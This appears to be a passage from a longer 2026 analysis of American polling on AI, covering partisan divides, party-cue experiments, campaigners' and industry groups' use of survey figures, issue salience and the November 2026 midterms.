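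AP-NORC found a similar split when it asked about priorities. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate economic growth and competing with countries like China as highly important, while Democrats cared more about environmental harm, according to Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*.

Many Republicans don't seem to know where Trump stands on AI. In *Trump and AI* (2026), the topline of an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, with 42% not sure. Asked what Trump prioritises in AI, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% were not sure. They themselves prioritised safety over innovation by 73% to 18%. At least 15% of Republicans (73 + 42 − 100) chose safety while believing that Trump puts innovation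 first. Many others were not aware of disagreeing with him.

Trump's position became clearer on 29 September, when he met technology executives at the White House and argued that AI companies should regulate themselves. The executives signed a voluntary accord that Trump called morally binding, according to a Chinese-language NOWnews report, *川普高調替AI改名「超級智慧」！民調僅25%挺他 法律效力也成謎*. Most of the polls in this comparison came before that meeting, so they may understate how much he could influence opinion.

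Approval of his handling of AI varies across polls of all adults or voters, mostly because the share of people giving no opinion varies. In three polls taken within two weeks, approval was 19% in the mid-September poll, 25% in Quinnipiac's and 31% in AP-NORC's. The shares who neither approved nor disapproved were 29%, 17% and 2%, respectively. Among people who gave an opinion, approval was 27%, 30% and 32%.

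Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. Rothschild (2026) reports in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that a New York Times/Siena poll the same month gave Republicans a small edge.

### How the gap opened

Republicans used to be the more sceptical party, but since December 2024 their average support for AI development has exceeded that of Democrats. The best evidence on the timing comes from *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026), which describes an automated survey that has recruited 11 new Americans a day through Prolific since 18 April 2024. Respondents rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a scale from −3 to 3. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered. Average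 support among all respondents fell from 0.99 over the first 30 days to 0.46 over the last 30.

Eleven people a day is only about 330 a month, before splitting them by party, so the crossover could have come somewhat earlier or later. The statement also invites agreement, which probably inflates support in both parties but can't easily explain why they changed places. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey also found more support for AI development among Democrats.

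Republicans and Democrats have also moved apart in how they rate AI companies. In the annual Axios Harris poll, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. In 2026, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

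Trust in regulators changed even more. The table shows the shares with little or no confidence in them, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
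| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Distrust of companies was 59% among all adults in both years, even though Republicans had become more trusting and Democrats less trusting.

### Why the timing is weak evidence about leaders

Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have won over Republicans and put off Democrats, but the timing also fits other explanations. Jones offers three and calls them speculation. Republicans may have liked the growing commercial use of AI, Democrats may have disliked its association with Elon Musk, or people may see more to gain from a powerful technology when their own party is about to control the government.

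The last explanation is plausible because the crossover came after Trump won the election but before he took office. His policies as president can't have started it, though what he said during the campaign might have. Pew Research Center's results also fit this explanation. Distrust of government regulation went from 16 points higher among Republicans to 13 points higher among Democrats, a swing of 29 points, while the party difference for companies swung by 13. A Democrat who trusted President Biden's officials to regulate AI and doesn't trust Trump's may not have changed their mind about AI.

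Anthropic is an exception among the companies, with a party gap of only one point. It infuriated the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The small gap suggests that a company's relations with the administration matter, because if Democrats had simply turned against AI, they should have soured on Anthropic too. But Anthropic differs from OpenAI in other ways, and the gap could also be small because two effects cancel out, with Republicans liking AI companies more in general but Anthropic less.

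Age can't explain much of the party gap, although Axios suggests it may also contribute because young people lean left and worry about entry-level jobs. The share who expected AI to harm jobs and wages for people like them ranged from 33% among millennials to 42% among Generation Z, a difference of 9 points. Even if the share of Generation Z were 10 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, that would produce a party gap of only about one point (0.10 × 9), but the actual gap on harm to careers and wages was 8 points.

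Some differences between the parties are older than Trump's second term. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which uses surveys from 2022 and 2023, found less support for government regulation of AI among Republican officials than among Democratic ones. Also, if some voters who like AI became Republicans, the average Republican would view AI more favourably even if nobody had changed their mind about it. Jones surveys new people every day, so his data can't rule this out. And politicians watch polls, so a leader may be following voters rather than persuading them.

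### How researchers test a party cue

A party cue is information about which party or politician favours a position, given in or around a poll question. It can change the answers of people who know little about a bill and trust their party's judgement of it, people who infer what the bill contains from who supports it, and loyal supporters who back their party whatever the bill says.

To measure the effect, researchers run a split-sample experiment in which everybody reads about the same policy but the supporter named varies at random. One group should see no label. Without it, researchers can measure only the sum of two effects:

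own party's label − other party's label = (own party's label − no label) + (no label − other party's label)

A 20-point difference between the two labels could mean that support rises by 20 points when people's own party backs a policy, that it falls by 20 when the other party does, or some of each. This matters for an AI treaty because a party's endorsement would increase support in the first case and reduce it in the second.

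The political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope ran the best-known experiment with Trump's name, published in 2019 as *Does Party Trump Ideology?* Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements on the same issues, so the researchers could truthfully attribute either position to him. Republicans tended to follow him in both directions. This was most common among strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and, more surprisingly, people who called themselves conservatives. Conservatives who accept a liberal policy because Trump backs it are acting on loyalty rather than ideology.

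### What Trump's endorsement is worth

Politico and Public First measured that loyalty in October 2025 by showing 2,051 adults pairs of hypothetical bills. Each bill was described only by its measurable effects, such as changes in taxes, jobs or grocery prices, and by whether Trump, Republican lawmakers or Democrats supported or opposed it. The pollsters could then work out how large a tax rise would cancel out an endorsement.

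Newsmax (2025) reports that Trump's voters would accept about $65 a month in higher taxes for a bill he backed, and $27 for one backed by Republican lawmakers. People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 would accept $61 for a bill backed by Democrats, and would support one backed by Trump only if it cut their taxes by at least $33. The $65 and $61 are nearly the same, so they don't support Newsmax's claim that Trump's voters would pay almost twice as much for their own side's policies as Democratic voters would. The figure that is about half of $65 is the $33, which measures opposition to Trump.

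These prices probably overstate how much an endorsement would matter for a real AI bill. The hypothetical bills had no subject, so respondents had little else to go on, and nobody had to pay the tax. The relative size of the effects may be more useful than the amounts. Among Trump's voters, his endorsement counted for more than twice as much as an endorsement from other Republicans.

Two months later, a poll by Politico and Public First randomly attributed each proposed bill either to Democrats or to Trump and Republicans. The label changed support by 20 to 30 points. Republican support for forgiving student loans, traditionally a Democratic policy, reached 50% when the proposal was attributed to Trump, almost as high as Democratic support. Both parties supported a 10% income tax cut attributed to Democrats, but Democratic support fell sharply when it was attributed to Republicans. Only half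 of Republicans supported loan forgiveness even with Trump's name on it, so Newsmax goes too far in saying that the substance "didn't matter".

A Morning Consult poll seems to contradict these results. In March 2026, it asked 1,100 Americans about 25 economic policies and found that support barely depended on who proposed them. *Americans Have Broad Agreement on Economic Policy* (Yokley, 2026) reports that 80% supported the child tax credit whether it was attributed to Trump or the Democrats. But total support can stay the same even when labels have large effects within each party. Suppose everyone belongs to one of two equally large parties, and a policy gets 90% support in the party that proposes it and 70% in the other. Total support is then 80% under either label, although switching the label changes support within each party by 20 points. Pollsters therefore have to compare the labels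 within each party to know whether they mattered.

### A trade agreement as a stand-in for an AI treaty

The experiments that come closest to testing an AI treaty are about trade. *Uncertain Signals* (Ma and Miles, 2025) reports a March 2023 experiment in which 964 people read that the United States had negotiated a free trade agreement with the United Kingdom and that Congress would now vote on it. One group read nothing more. The others also read that most Democrats in Congress, most Republicans or most members of both parties supported or opposed the agreement.

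The table gives the estimated change in support, in percentage points, from their regression table. The margins are 1.96 times the standard errors.

| What respondents learned | Change in support | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Own party opposes the agreement | −19 | ±11 |
| Both parties oppose it | −15 | ±9 |
| The other party supports it | −13 | ±9 |
| The other party opposes it | −2 | ±8 |
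| Own party supports it | −0.5 | ±9 |
| Both parties support it | +6 | ±7 |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures (22 points for opposition from one's own party and 10 for support from the other party), but the pattern is the same. Bad news about the agreement lowered support, and good news had no detectable effect.

One possible reason is that support had little room to rise, since about 80% of the whole sample was in favour. Ma and Miles can't rule this out, but they found the same asymmetry when they asked whether the agreement would benefit respondents, their community or the country, where the starting levels were lower. They suggest that negative cues make people anxious about losing out. The gains from trade are spread thinly over everyone, while the losses fall heavily on some places and workers, so a warning from their own party may make people worry about their jobs.

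In a second experiment in July 2023, 974 people considered a trade agreement with Japan, and the pattern was similar. The experiment also covered an income tax cut and looser rules on teenage employment, and party cues had no significant effect on either. The tax result conflicts with Politico's, though Ma and Miles named only members of Congress, while Politico's Republican label included Trump. Both trade experiments used a volunteer panel, and in the first, 64% of respondents were men and 65% had a college degree. People with less education might rely on cues more.

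Like a trade agreement, an AI treaty would be long and technical, few voters would read it, and it would start with broad support. Two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it, so in practice it would need votes from both parties. In the Maryland survey, 71% of Republicans favoured the treaty on large-scale AI. As a rough calculation, if opposition from Republicans in Congress lowered that by 19 points, as in the trade result, 52% would still be in favour (41% to 63% given the margin of error). Support among Democrats, at 84%, need not change, because opposition from the other party had no detectable effect. The treaty would then keep its overall majority but become a partisan issue.

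The real effect could be smaller if cues work mainly through fear of losing one's job, since they may matter less for a treaty that people see as a safety measure. It could be larger because the trade partners were friendly democracies, while an AI treaty would probably include China, which would give opponents another fear to appeal to. Politico's poll also suggests that opposition from Trump would reduce Republican support more than opposition from Republicans in Congress would.

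### Experiments on AI itself

One experiment has combined party labels with a question about halting AI, but the labels showed which party was to blame for deceptive uses of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) surveyed 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents in June 2024. A random third read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, such as faked recordings, and another third read about such uses by Republican candidates. The rest read nothing. Respondents then rated a statement calling for an immediate, temporary ban on building and using powerful AI.

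Democrats who read about deception became more supportive of a halt whichever party was to blame. Even a party's opponents did not punish it for the deception. In a separate experiment, where the information did not name a party, 38% of people who read about deception supported a halt, compared with 29% of those who read nothing. An example of AI doing harm can therefore raise support for stopping it.

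This doesn't show what would happen if a party endorsed a halt, because respondents weren't told which party wanted one. The researchers' statement also came without an opposing argument. Among people who read nothing, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a halt. The margin of error for that 11-point gap is about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. Republicans were therefore more likely than Democrats to support stopping AI a little over four months before the election, which is consistent with Jones's finding that they became the party more in favor of developing it only later.

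No published experiment seems to have named Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders or Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon as a supporter or opponent of an AI policy. Testing these names would be useful. Sanders is a sponsor of the bill to pause AI, and Bannon also wants limits on the technology despite his ties to Trump. Republicans who reject a treaty backed by Sanders might accept the same treaty if Bannon backed it.

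If 71% of Republicans support a treaty without a label, such an experiment would need only about 350 Republicans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point fall, or roughly 1,050 for three versions. It would be harder to design the experiment without misleading participants. Barber and Pope could use real statements on both sides, but Trump has opposed slowing AI down, so researchers could test his support for a halt only as a hypothetical.

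*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), an experiment under way in autumn 2026, tests the effect of thinking about one's own social group rather than the effect of party labels or leaders. The registered plan is to recruit 600 to 800 people and randomly assign a third to think about an economic group they belong to, a third to think about a cultural group, and a third to skip this step. Everyone then answers questions on AI policy and divides $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. The published plan lists inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination as the policy topics and mentions no politicians. The registry had no results.

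The experiment is also too small to reliably detect modest effects. With 600 participants, the smallest difference between two groups that it could reliably detect is about 0.28 standard deviations, or about 14 percentage points on a yes/no question that divides people evenly. A difference in the effect between the economic and cultural groups would have to be twice as large to be detected reliably.

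### What makes a new issue partisan

Party cues can work only once the parties have taken sides, and on AI they did so slowly. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied the earlier period, when AI laws often passed with votes from both parties, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined four laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They argue that a new issue can become partisan through how politicians define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue gets attached to.

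Idaho's 2019 law on algorithms that assess defendants before trial shows how the definition of a problem can affect party support. Supporters first presented the bill as a remedy for racial bias, and opponents disputed that the bias existed. The sponsor, a Republican, then dropped the requirement to prove the algorithms unbiased and argued only that the public should be able to see how they work. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurance pricing kept its focus on discrimination and passed on a party-line vote.

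In Illinois, whether the parties agreed depended on the policy tool. In 2019 both parties supported a law that required employers to inform applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that made certain employers report the race of applicants. The survey shows the same divide, with 67% of Democratic legislators and 38% of Republican ones favouring formal regulation over looser oversight.

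Politicians can sometimes choose which policy area a new issue falls under, a tactic Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping." A 2022 Colorado bill restricting facial recognition covered schools as well as the police, which seems to have kept it from becoming another argument about crime. The bill won some Republican votes and the support of six academics. The only opponents who testified were an industry association and one company.

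Only about 2% of the legislators invited to the study's survey took part. All four bills it examined became law, so they can't show how often partisanship killed a bill, and none concerned loss of control. Still, the four triggers help explain why the parties agree on human control and divide over international rules. Keeping AI under control is a new problem that neither party has claimed, while a treaty revives an old dispute about foreign institutions. When Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators whom they should listen to on AI, Democrats ranked bodies such as the United Nations significantly higher than Republicans did.

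Legislators can also be more divided than voters. Among the legislators surveyed, 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits. In the 2025 Maryland survey, about three-quarters of ordinary people in each party wanted a treaty against such weapons. If voters learn their representatives' positions and adopt them, the gap between Democratic and Republican voters could grow.

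## How campaigners of left, right and industry use the figures

Campaigners quote AI polls mostly to show politicians that the public is on the campaigners' side. Their percentages are usually accurate, but their slogans often leave out a condition that respondents saw, or count people with no opinion as opponents. Many campaigners also suggest that politicians who ignore these majorities will lose votes. There is less evidence for this, because voters in 2026 ranked AI low among their priorities even though most wanted it regulated.

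### The statement against superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, the former national security official Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* quotes the two conditions for lifting the prohibition, "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". With the statement, the institute released the Bryson Gillette survey, in which 64% wanted companies never to develop superhuman AI, or to wait until it is safe.

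The survey's categories seem designed with the statement in mind. Bryson Gillette sorted people into "bought in" and "not bought in", which echoes the statement's second condition, public consent. This is not improper, since anyone who sets that condition needs a way to measure consent.

Of the 64%, the people closest to the signatories are the 34% who would wait for confirmation of safety, not the 30% who said "never". Transformer's subheading got this the wrong way round, reporting that 30% of the public think superhuman AI should never be developed, "too", as if the signatories had asked for a permanent ban. (Transformer disclosed that the institute is a donor to its publisher.)

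The Future of Life Institute also highlighted that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", which is the share who chose "as quickly as possible". But Bryson Gillette counted 16% as bought in to superhuman AI, so about 11% must have wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes. That option is arguably a better description of the status quo, and including it raises support from 5% to 16%, which is still a small minority.

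An AI company could quote the same survey. In it, 67% considered solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to. For expert-level AI, 83% considered the most popular benefit, curing diseases, a good reason to go ahead, while 64% considered the most worrying risk, systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways, a good reason not to. The institute mentions that people see benefits but includes none of these figures in its highlights.

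The institute can defend its use of the survey fairly well. It published the full report, including the definitions. Respondents considered benefits as well as risks, read that developing such systems is controversial, and chose from options ranging from "never" to "as quickly as possible". The institute also asked independent researchers to do more such studies. It goes too far only when it calls the results "a clear mandate", because people can prefer caution without caring enough to demand it politically.

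Campaigners tested nearly the same wording again in February 2026, in a poll of 1,004 likely voters for the Human Statement, a set of principles on AI. In the topline results, *AI Principles* (2026), 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus and strong public support, 9% disagreed, and 24% were not sure.

Before that, respondents had chosen between six pairs of opposing statements. In the last pair, 80% preferred a statement that AI should serve people and stay under human control, and 10% preferred one that AI progress should move fast. The second statement gave respondents a reason to choose it, which was that heavy rules slow innovation and protect established companies. But the first also included protecting children, giving people rights over their data and holding companies responsible for harm, so somebody who cared only about children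 would have picked it. None of the opposing statements mentioned China.

Support for the prohibition looks weaker beside the other agree/disagree statements. Eighty-three percent agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and the same share agreed that operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly. In each case, 14% were not sure. The tendency to agree with statements and the influence of earlier questions should have affected all these answers about equally. So the prohibition's 14-point lower support and larger share of undecided people probably reflect real hesitation about a ban.

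### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The following week, Data for Progress published a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, and Common Dreams reported in its headline that 68% backed the "Sanders/Casar Bill". Sanders and Representative Greg Casar did not unveil the bill until 23 September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026). The voters polled can therefore only have judged a short description of it.

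Common Dreams doesn't give the exact question or say whether respondents learned who was proposing the bill, which affects how to read the 63% support among Republicans. If the question named Sanders, his name probably put some Republicans off, and the policy itself may be more popular with them than 63% suggests. If it didn't, the figure shows what Republicans thought before any cue from their leaders. In the trade experiment in the previous section, opposition from people's own party in Congress lowered support by about 19 points. A similar fall would leave Republican support for the bill at 44%.

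The definition of superintelligence could matter just as much. Common Dreams writes that the bill would ban AI systems capable of surpassing human cognition and "resisting human attempts to shut them down". If respondents read similar wording, many may have been rejecting machines that nobody can switch off, which is much easier than rejecting superintelligence in general. The question also combined a pause with a permanent ban, so voters who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both.

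Supporters of the bill can reply that Congress also votes yes or no on bills, without being offered milder alternatives. They can also point to similar results elsewhere, such as the 64% for an immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey and the 69% in the Human Statement poll. It is reasonable, then, to read the 68% as the share of voters who find the proposal acceptable, but the figure doesn't show how many would prefer it to strict safety standards. The Future of Life Institute's respondents rated each approach separately and gave heavily regulated development more support than a pause. When the AI Policy Institute made voters choose, they preferred standards to a temporary ban by 66% to 21%.

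Common Dreams adds that the result is consistent with polls in which people object to data centres near their homes. Those polls are weak support, because people can object to a data centre for purely local reasons and have no view on superintelligence.

### One poll for two audiences

Progressive and conservative outlets both used the Politico poll of September 2026, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The progressive Common Dreams presented it alongside a video in which Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, said that "political corruption" had enabled the AI threat. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), for a conservative audience, emphasised that left and right agree, and broke down the results by respondents' 2024 presidential vote.

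| Answer in the Politico poll (The Blaze) | All | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Pause AI development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue AI development | 31% | 40% | 28% |

The Blaze writes that both sides have "the same fear", which is roughly right, since 61% of the right and 72% of the left saw at least a moderate risk. They differ more on a pause, which the left favoured by 30 points and the right by only 4. Even if the sample included 800 people on the right, the margin of error for that lead would be more than 6 points, so the right may be evenly divided. The Blaze also writes that Americans are "on board" with pacing AI development, although the 48% in favour are less than half.

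Common Dreams didn't report any of the party splits, and none of the results it quotes are about corruption. Readers could easily think that 63% of Americans share Van Hollen's explanation of the danger as well as his worry about it.

Neither magazine misquoted a number, and readers expect political magazines to connect the news to their own causes. The Blaze was in some ways more careful, because it gave the sample size, the dates and the polling firm, and reminded readers that public belief in a danger doesn't make the danger real. Neither article included Politico's finding that respondents split over whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind other countries, though Politico may have published it later.

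The day before these results came out, Sanders and Bannon headlined the same Washington event on AI, the Pro-Human Assembly.

### Memos, op-eds and borrowed numbers

The consumer group Public Citizen makes the much broader claim that voters of both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", and that any lawmaker aligned with the industry is on the wrong side of public opinion. Its memo, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), draws on dozens of polls from the past decade.

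Because the memo uses dozens of polls, it is hard to accuse it of picking one convenient result. The Annenberg survey backs its claim that voters support aggressive regulation, finding a large majority for more regulation even with a balanced question. But Quinnipiac's September poll, which came after the memo, contradicts the claim that voters overwhelmingly oppose developing AI at all, since only 30% chose even a temporary stop.

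A true figure can mislead when it is quoted without the share of people who had no opinion. Sanders's Wall Street Journal op-ed, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, cites a Quinnipiac poll in which only 5% thought AI development was being led by people and organisations that represent their interests. Most readers will probably assume that nearly everyone else disagreed. Quinnipiac University (2025) asked the question a year earlier and also found 5% saying yes, but 37% said no and 54% said they didn't know enough. Sanders could fairly answer that 5% is a terrible result either way, since only 12% (5 / (5 + 37)) of the people who took a side in 2025 said yes.

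Left-wing campaigners also cite figures from the right. Demand Progress, a progressive group, cited a poll by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, in *Instead of Listening to Americans*, a press release against Senator Ted Cruz's approach to AI. The poll found that 90% of Americans want Congress to put child safety ahead of the tech industry's growth. A Republican senator can't easily dismiss a conservative think tank's poll as left-wing. But few people would choose an industry's growth over children's safety, whatever they think of AI. Someone who wants Congress to protect children from chatbots may also have no opinion about losing control of superintelligence.

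The same press release gives two results from Demand Progress's own poll. Seventy-nine percent wanted AI companies to prove their systems are safe before releasing them, and 57% wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". The policies differ, but the mention of slower progress probably accounts for part of the 22-point gap. To its credit, Demand Progress published both results, and it has also asked balanced questions. In November 2025 it asked 2,257 likely voters whether they trusted or distrusted AI companies to prioritise safety adequately. Seventy percent distrusted them and 12% trusted them; among Republicans, 58% distrusted them (Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025)).

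### What the industry can quote

The AI industry's campaign groups seem to publish much less polling than their critics, possibly because so many results are bad for the industry. The groups have relied more on election spending. The largest pro-industry network is Leading the Future, a group of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It also has a nonprofit arm that can run issue advertisements without disclosing who paid for them, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

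The network's message draws on ideas that poll well. In September its strategist Zac Moffatt spoke of leading the world by "embracing innovation" and of policies that "protect workers, families, and communities", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise protecting workers, but only about half want it to prioritise promoting innovation.

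The industry has some figures it could use. America's New Majority Project, which is Republican-aligned, found much less support for limits after respondents had considered China. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% considered it important to compete with China in AI. A slogan like "Americans want to win the AI race" would be accurate in the same limited way as many slogans of the industry's opponents, and would leave out the 81% in the same poll who put safety ahead of staying ahead in innovation.

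People's behavior is a better argument for the industry. Among American voters, 53% use an AI tool at least once a week, according to Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, a polling report for the Rainey Center, a policy group. People who use a product every week presumably don't want it banned, which is another reason to doubt Public Citizen's claim that the public opposes AI's deployment. But using a chatbot to write emails doesn't imply any opinion on whether companies should build AI smarter than humans.

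AI companies also pay for campaigns on the other side. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports politicians who favour AI safety rules, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. Readers who discount a poll because "the industry" paid for it should therefore check which company paid. Anthropic might gain from rules that its rivals find harder to meet, or it might believe what it says about the danger.

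Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that AI super PACs changed tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash. According to HR NEWS's summary of that investigation, the two biggest networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then largely stopped, with only 5% of their direct spending going to contested general-election races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) also reports that both largely withdrew from directly supporting candidates in the general election. Unpopularity may explain this for Leading the Future, but it explains less well why Public First withdrew, since that network wants the stricter rules that most voters favour. Perhaps voters dislike any money from AI companies, or both networks had already got most of what they wanted from the primaries.

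### Agreement and salience

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, especially when they vote. Nearly everyone can agree on an issue that has almost no salience. Most people would agree that their town should have clean bus shelters, but hardly anyone chooses a mayor for that reason.

Campaigners often blur the difference between what voters want and what they vote on. The AI Policy Institute, whose sister organisation campaigns for AI legislation, polled eight states for its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*. Politicians pay special attention to battleground voters, but these voters may want guardrails without basing their vote on them. Just before the midterms, Mousicos reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, under a headline suggesting that this "could impact" how people vote. That is possible, but opposition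 alone is little evidence that the issue will affect their votes.

How important people say AI is depends heavily on whether they are asked about it alone or alongside other issues. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll that asked how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation. Harbath reports a question on whether presidential candidates in 2028 should have a plan for AI regulation and job protection. Other polls asked about AI alongside other issues. Blue Rose Research (2026) compared 39 issues in January. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new group founded by Alex Bores, a former New York legislator who supports AI regulation.

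| Poll | What it measured | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harbath | Importance of a candidate's plan, asked alone | 81% essential or important |
| Balara | Urgency of regulation, asked alone | 77% extremely or very urgent |
| Jain | Voters' two most important issues | 6% named AI |
| Blue Rose Research | Rank among 39 issues | 29th |
| Gold | Rank among 13 issues | 13th |

When a question mentions only AI, people can call it urgent without ranking anything else lower. Harbath's 81% also includes people who mainly want a plan to protect jobs. The rankings are a better guide to voting, but they can understate how much AI matters to people who worry about losing their jobs to it, because those people may choose "jobs" or "the economy" from the list.

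Bores's group had reason to be disappointed by the last row. AI ranked last even though the poll took place in the month when Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone. Gold's headline instead reported the poll's finding that the public wants a say in AI development. That is fair as news, but the ranking matters more to a politician deciding what to campaign on.

Jain reports that in The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and 25% thought so but didn't put AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% of voters therefore thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, which is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among everybody else, about 5% put AI in their top two ((6 − 2) / (100 − 27)). Expecting AI to end humanity seems to make people hardly any more likely to treat it as a political priority.

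The headline on Jain's results, that these voters "don't care", is too strong. Respondents could pick only two priorities, so a person might choose the cost of living and health care and still care a good deal about AI. Others may expect extinction in the distant future, or believe that no politician can prevent it. Some probably called extinction likely without having thought about it much, which would also explain why the answer has so little connection with their priorities.

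A rough calculation shows why salience matters to a candidate. Suppose half of all voters support a candidate, 80% of those supporters disagree with the candidate about AI, and 2% of those who disagree would switch to the opponent because of it. The candidate's share of the vote falls by

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.008

or 0.8 points, and the opponent gains as much. The resulting 1.6-point change in the margin would decide only very close races, even though most of the candidate's own supporters disagree with the candidate.

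Issues can quickly become more important to voters, however. In Blue Rose's January poll, AI still ranked low, but it had gained more importance over the past year than any other issue. Jain compares AI to abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. On this view, a serious accident could lead people to vote on views about AI that they already share, and polls taken beforehand would not show how many would do so.

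### The midterms of November 2026

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in NBC's midterm exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, which appears to contradict the low rankings. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), apparently describing the same result, said that a majority of voters had called data centres "a top issue".

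The exit poll measured something slightly different. Voters could call several issues major factors, including some that weren't near the top of their concerns. The 56% combines "crucial" and "major" answers. By comparison, majorities of women, Latinos and young voters called the cost of living crucial, according to CBS News (2026), which described the election as a referendum on Trump. The 56% also includes anyone who voted because of a planned data centre nearby, whether or not they have worried about AI escaping human control.

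Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. In the ballot measures, voters didn't have to weigh a data centre against inflation or the war with Iran, so opposing it was enough to decide their vote. According to Gage, 40 of 41 local measures on data centres, across ten states, went against the industry. Broad agreement can evidently decide the result when voters face a single question, but Americans don't hold national referendums, so they won't vote on an AI treaty this way.

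Campaigners for stricter rules spent $44.4 million on the election, compared with $27.9 million by pro-industry groups, and all eleven candidates whom two of their super PACs targeted lost, according to Gage. But Democrats swept the country, and many candidates would have lost anyway. If each of the eleven had an 80% chance of losing without the campaign, all of them would lose about one time in twelve (0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.09). At 90%, all of them would lose nearly one time in three. A national swing makes this even more likely, because candidates of the same party tend to lose together.

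The swing can't explain every result, and money didn't reliably win votes for either side. Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, lost after the campaign group Guardrails Alliance had spent over $1 million against him, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports. But Bores lost his Democratic primary in June even though supporters of regulation spent $19 million on the race, against $8 million from the industry's network, according to ynet's Hebrew-language report *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026).

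ynet credits the winners' success to translating the fear of extinction into everyday problems, such as lost jobs, children's safety and above all data centres. Democrats ran no advertisements mentioning data centres between 2020 and 2024, but they ran 659 in this election. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. This fits the Seismic Foundation's message tests, in which jobs and children did better than existential risk. Because the winners campaigned on everyday problems, many of these votes are weak evidence of voters' views on loss of control. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia did warn that AI "risks human extinction", but he did so in his victory speech, after people had voted.

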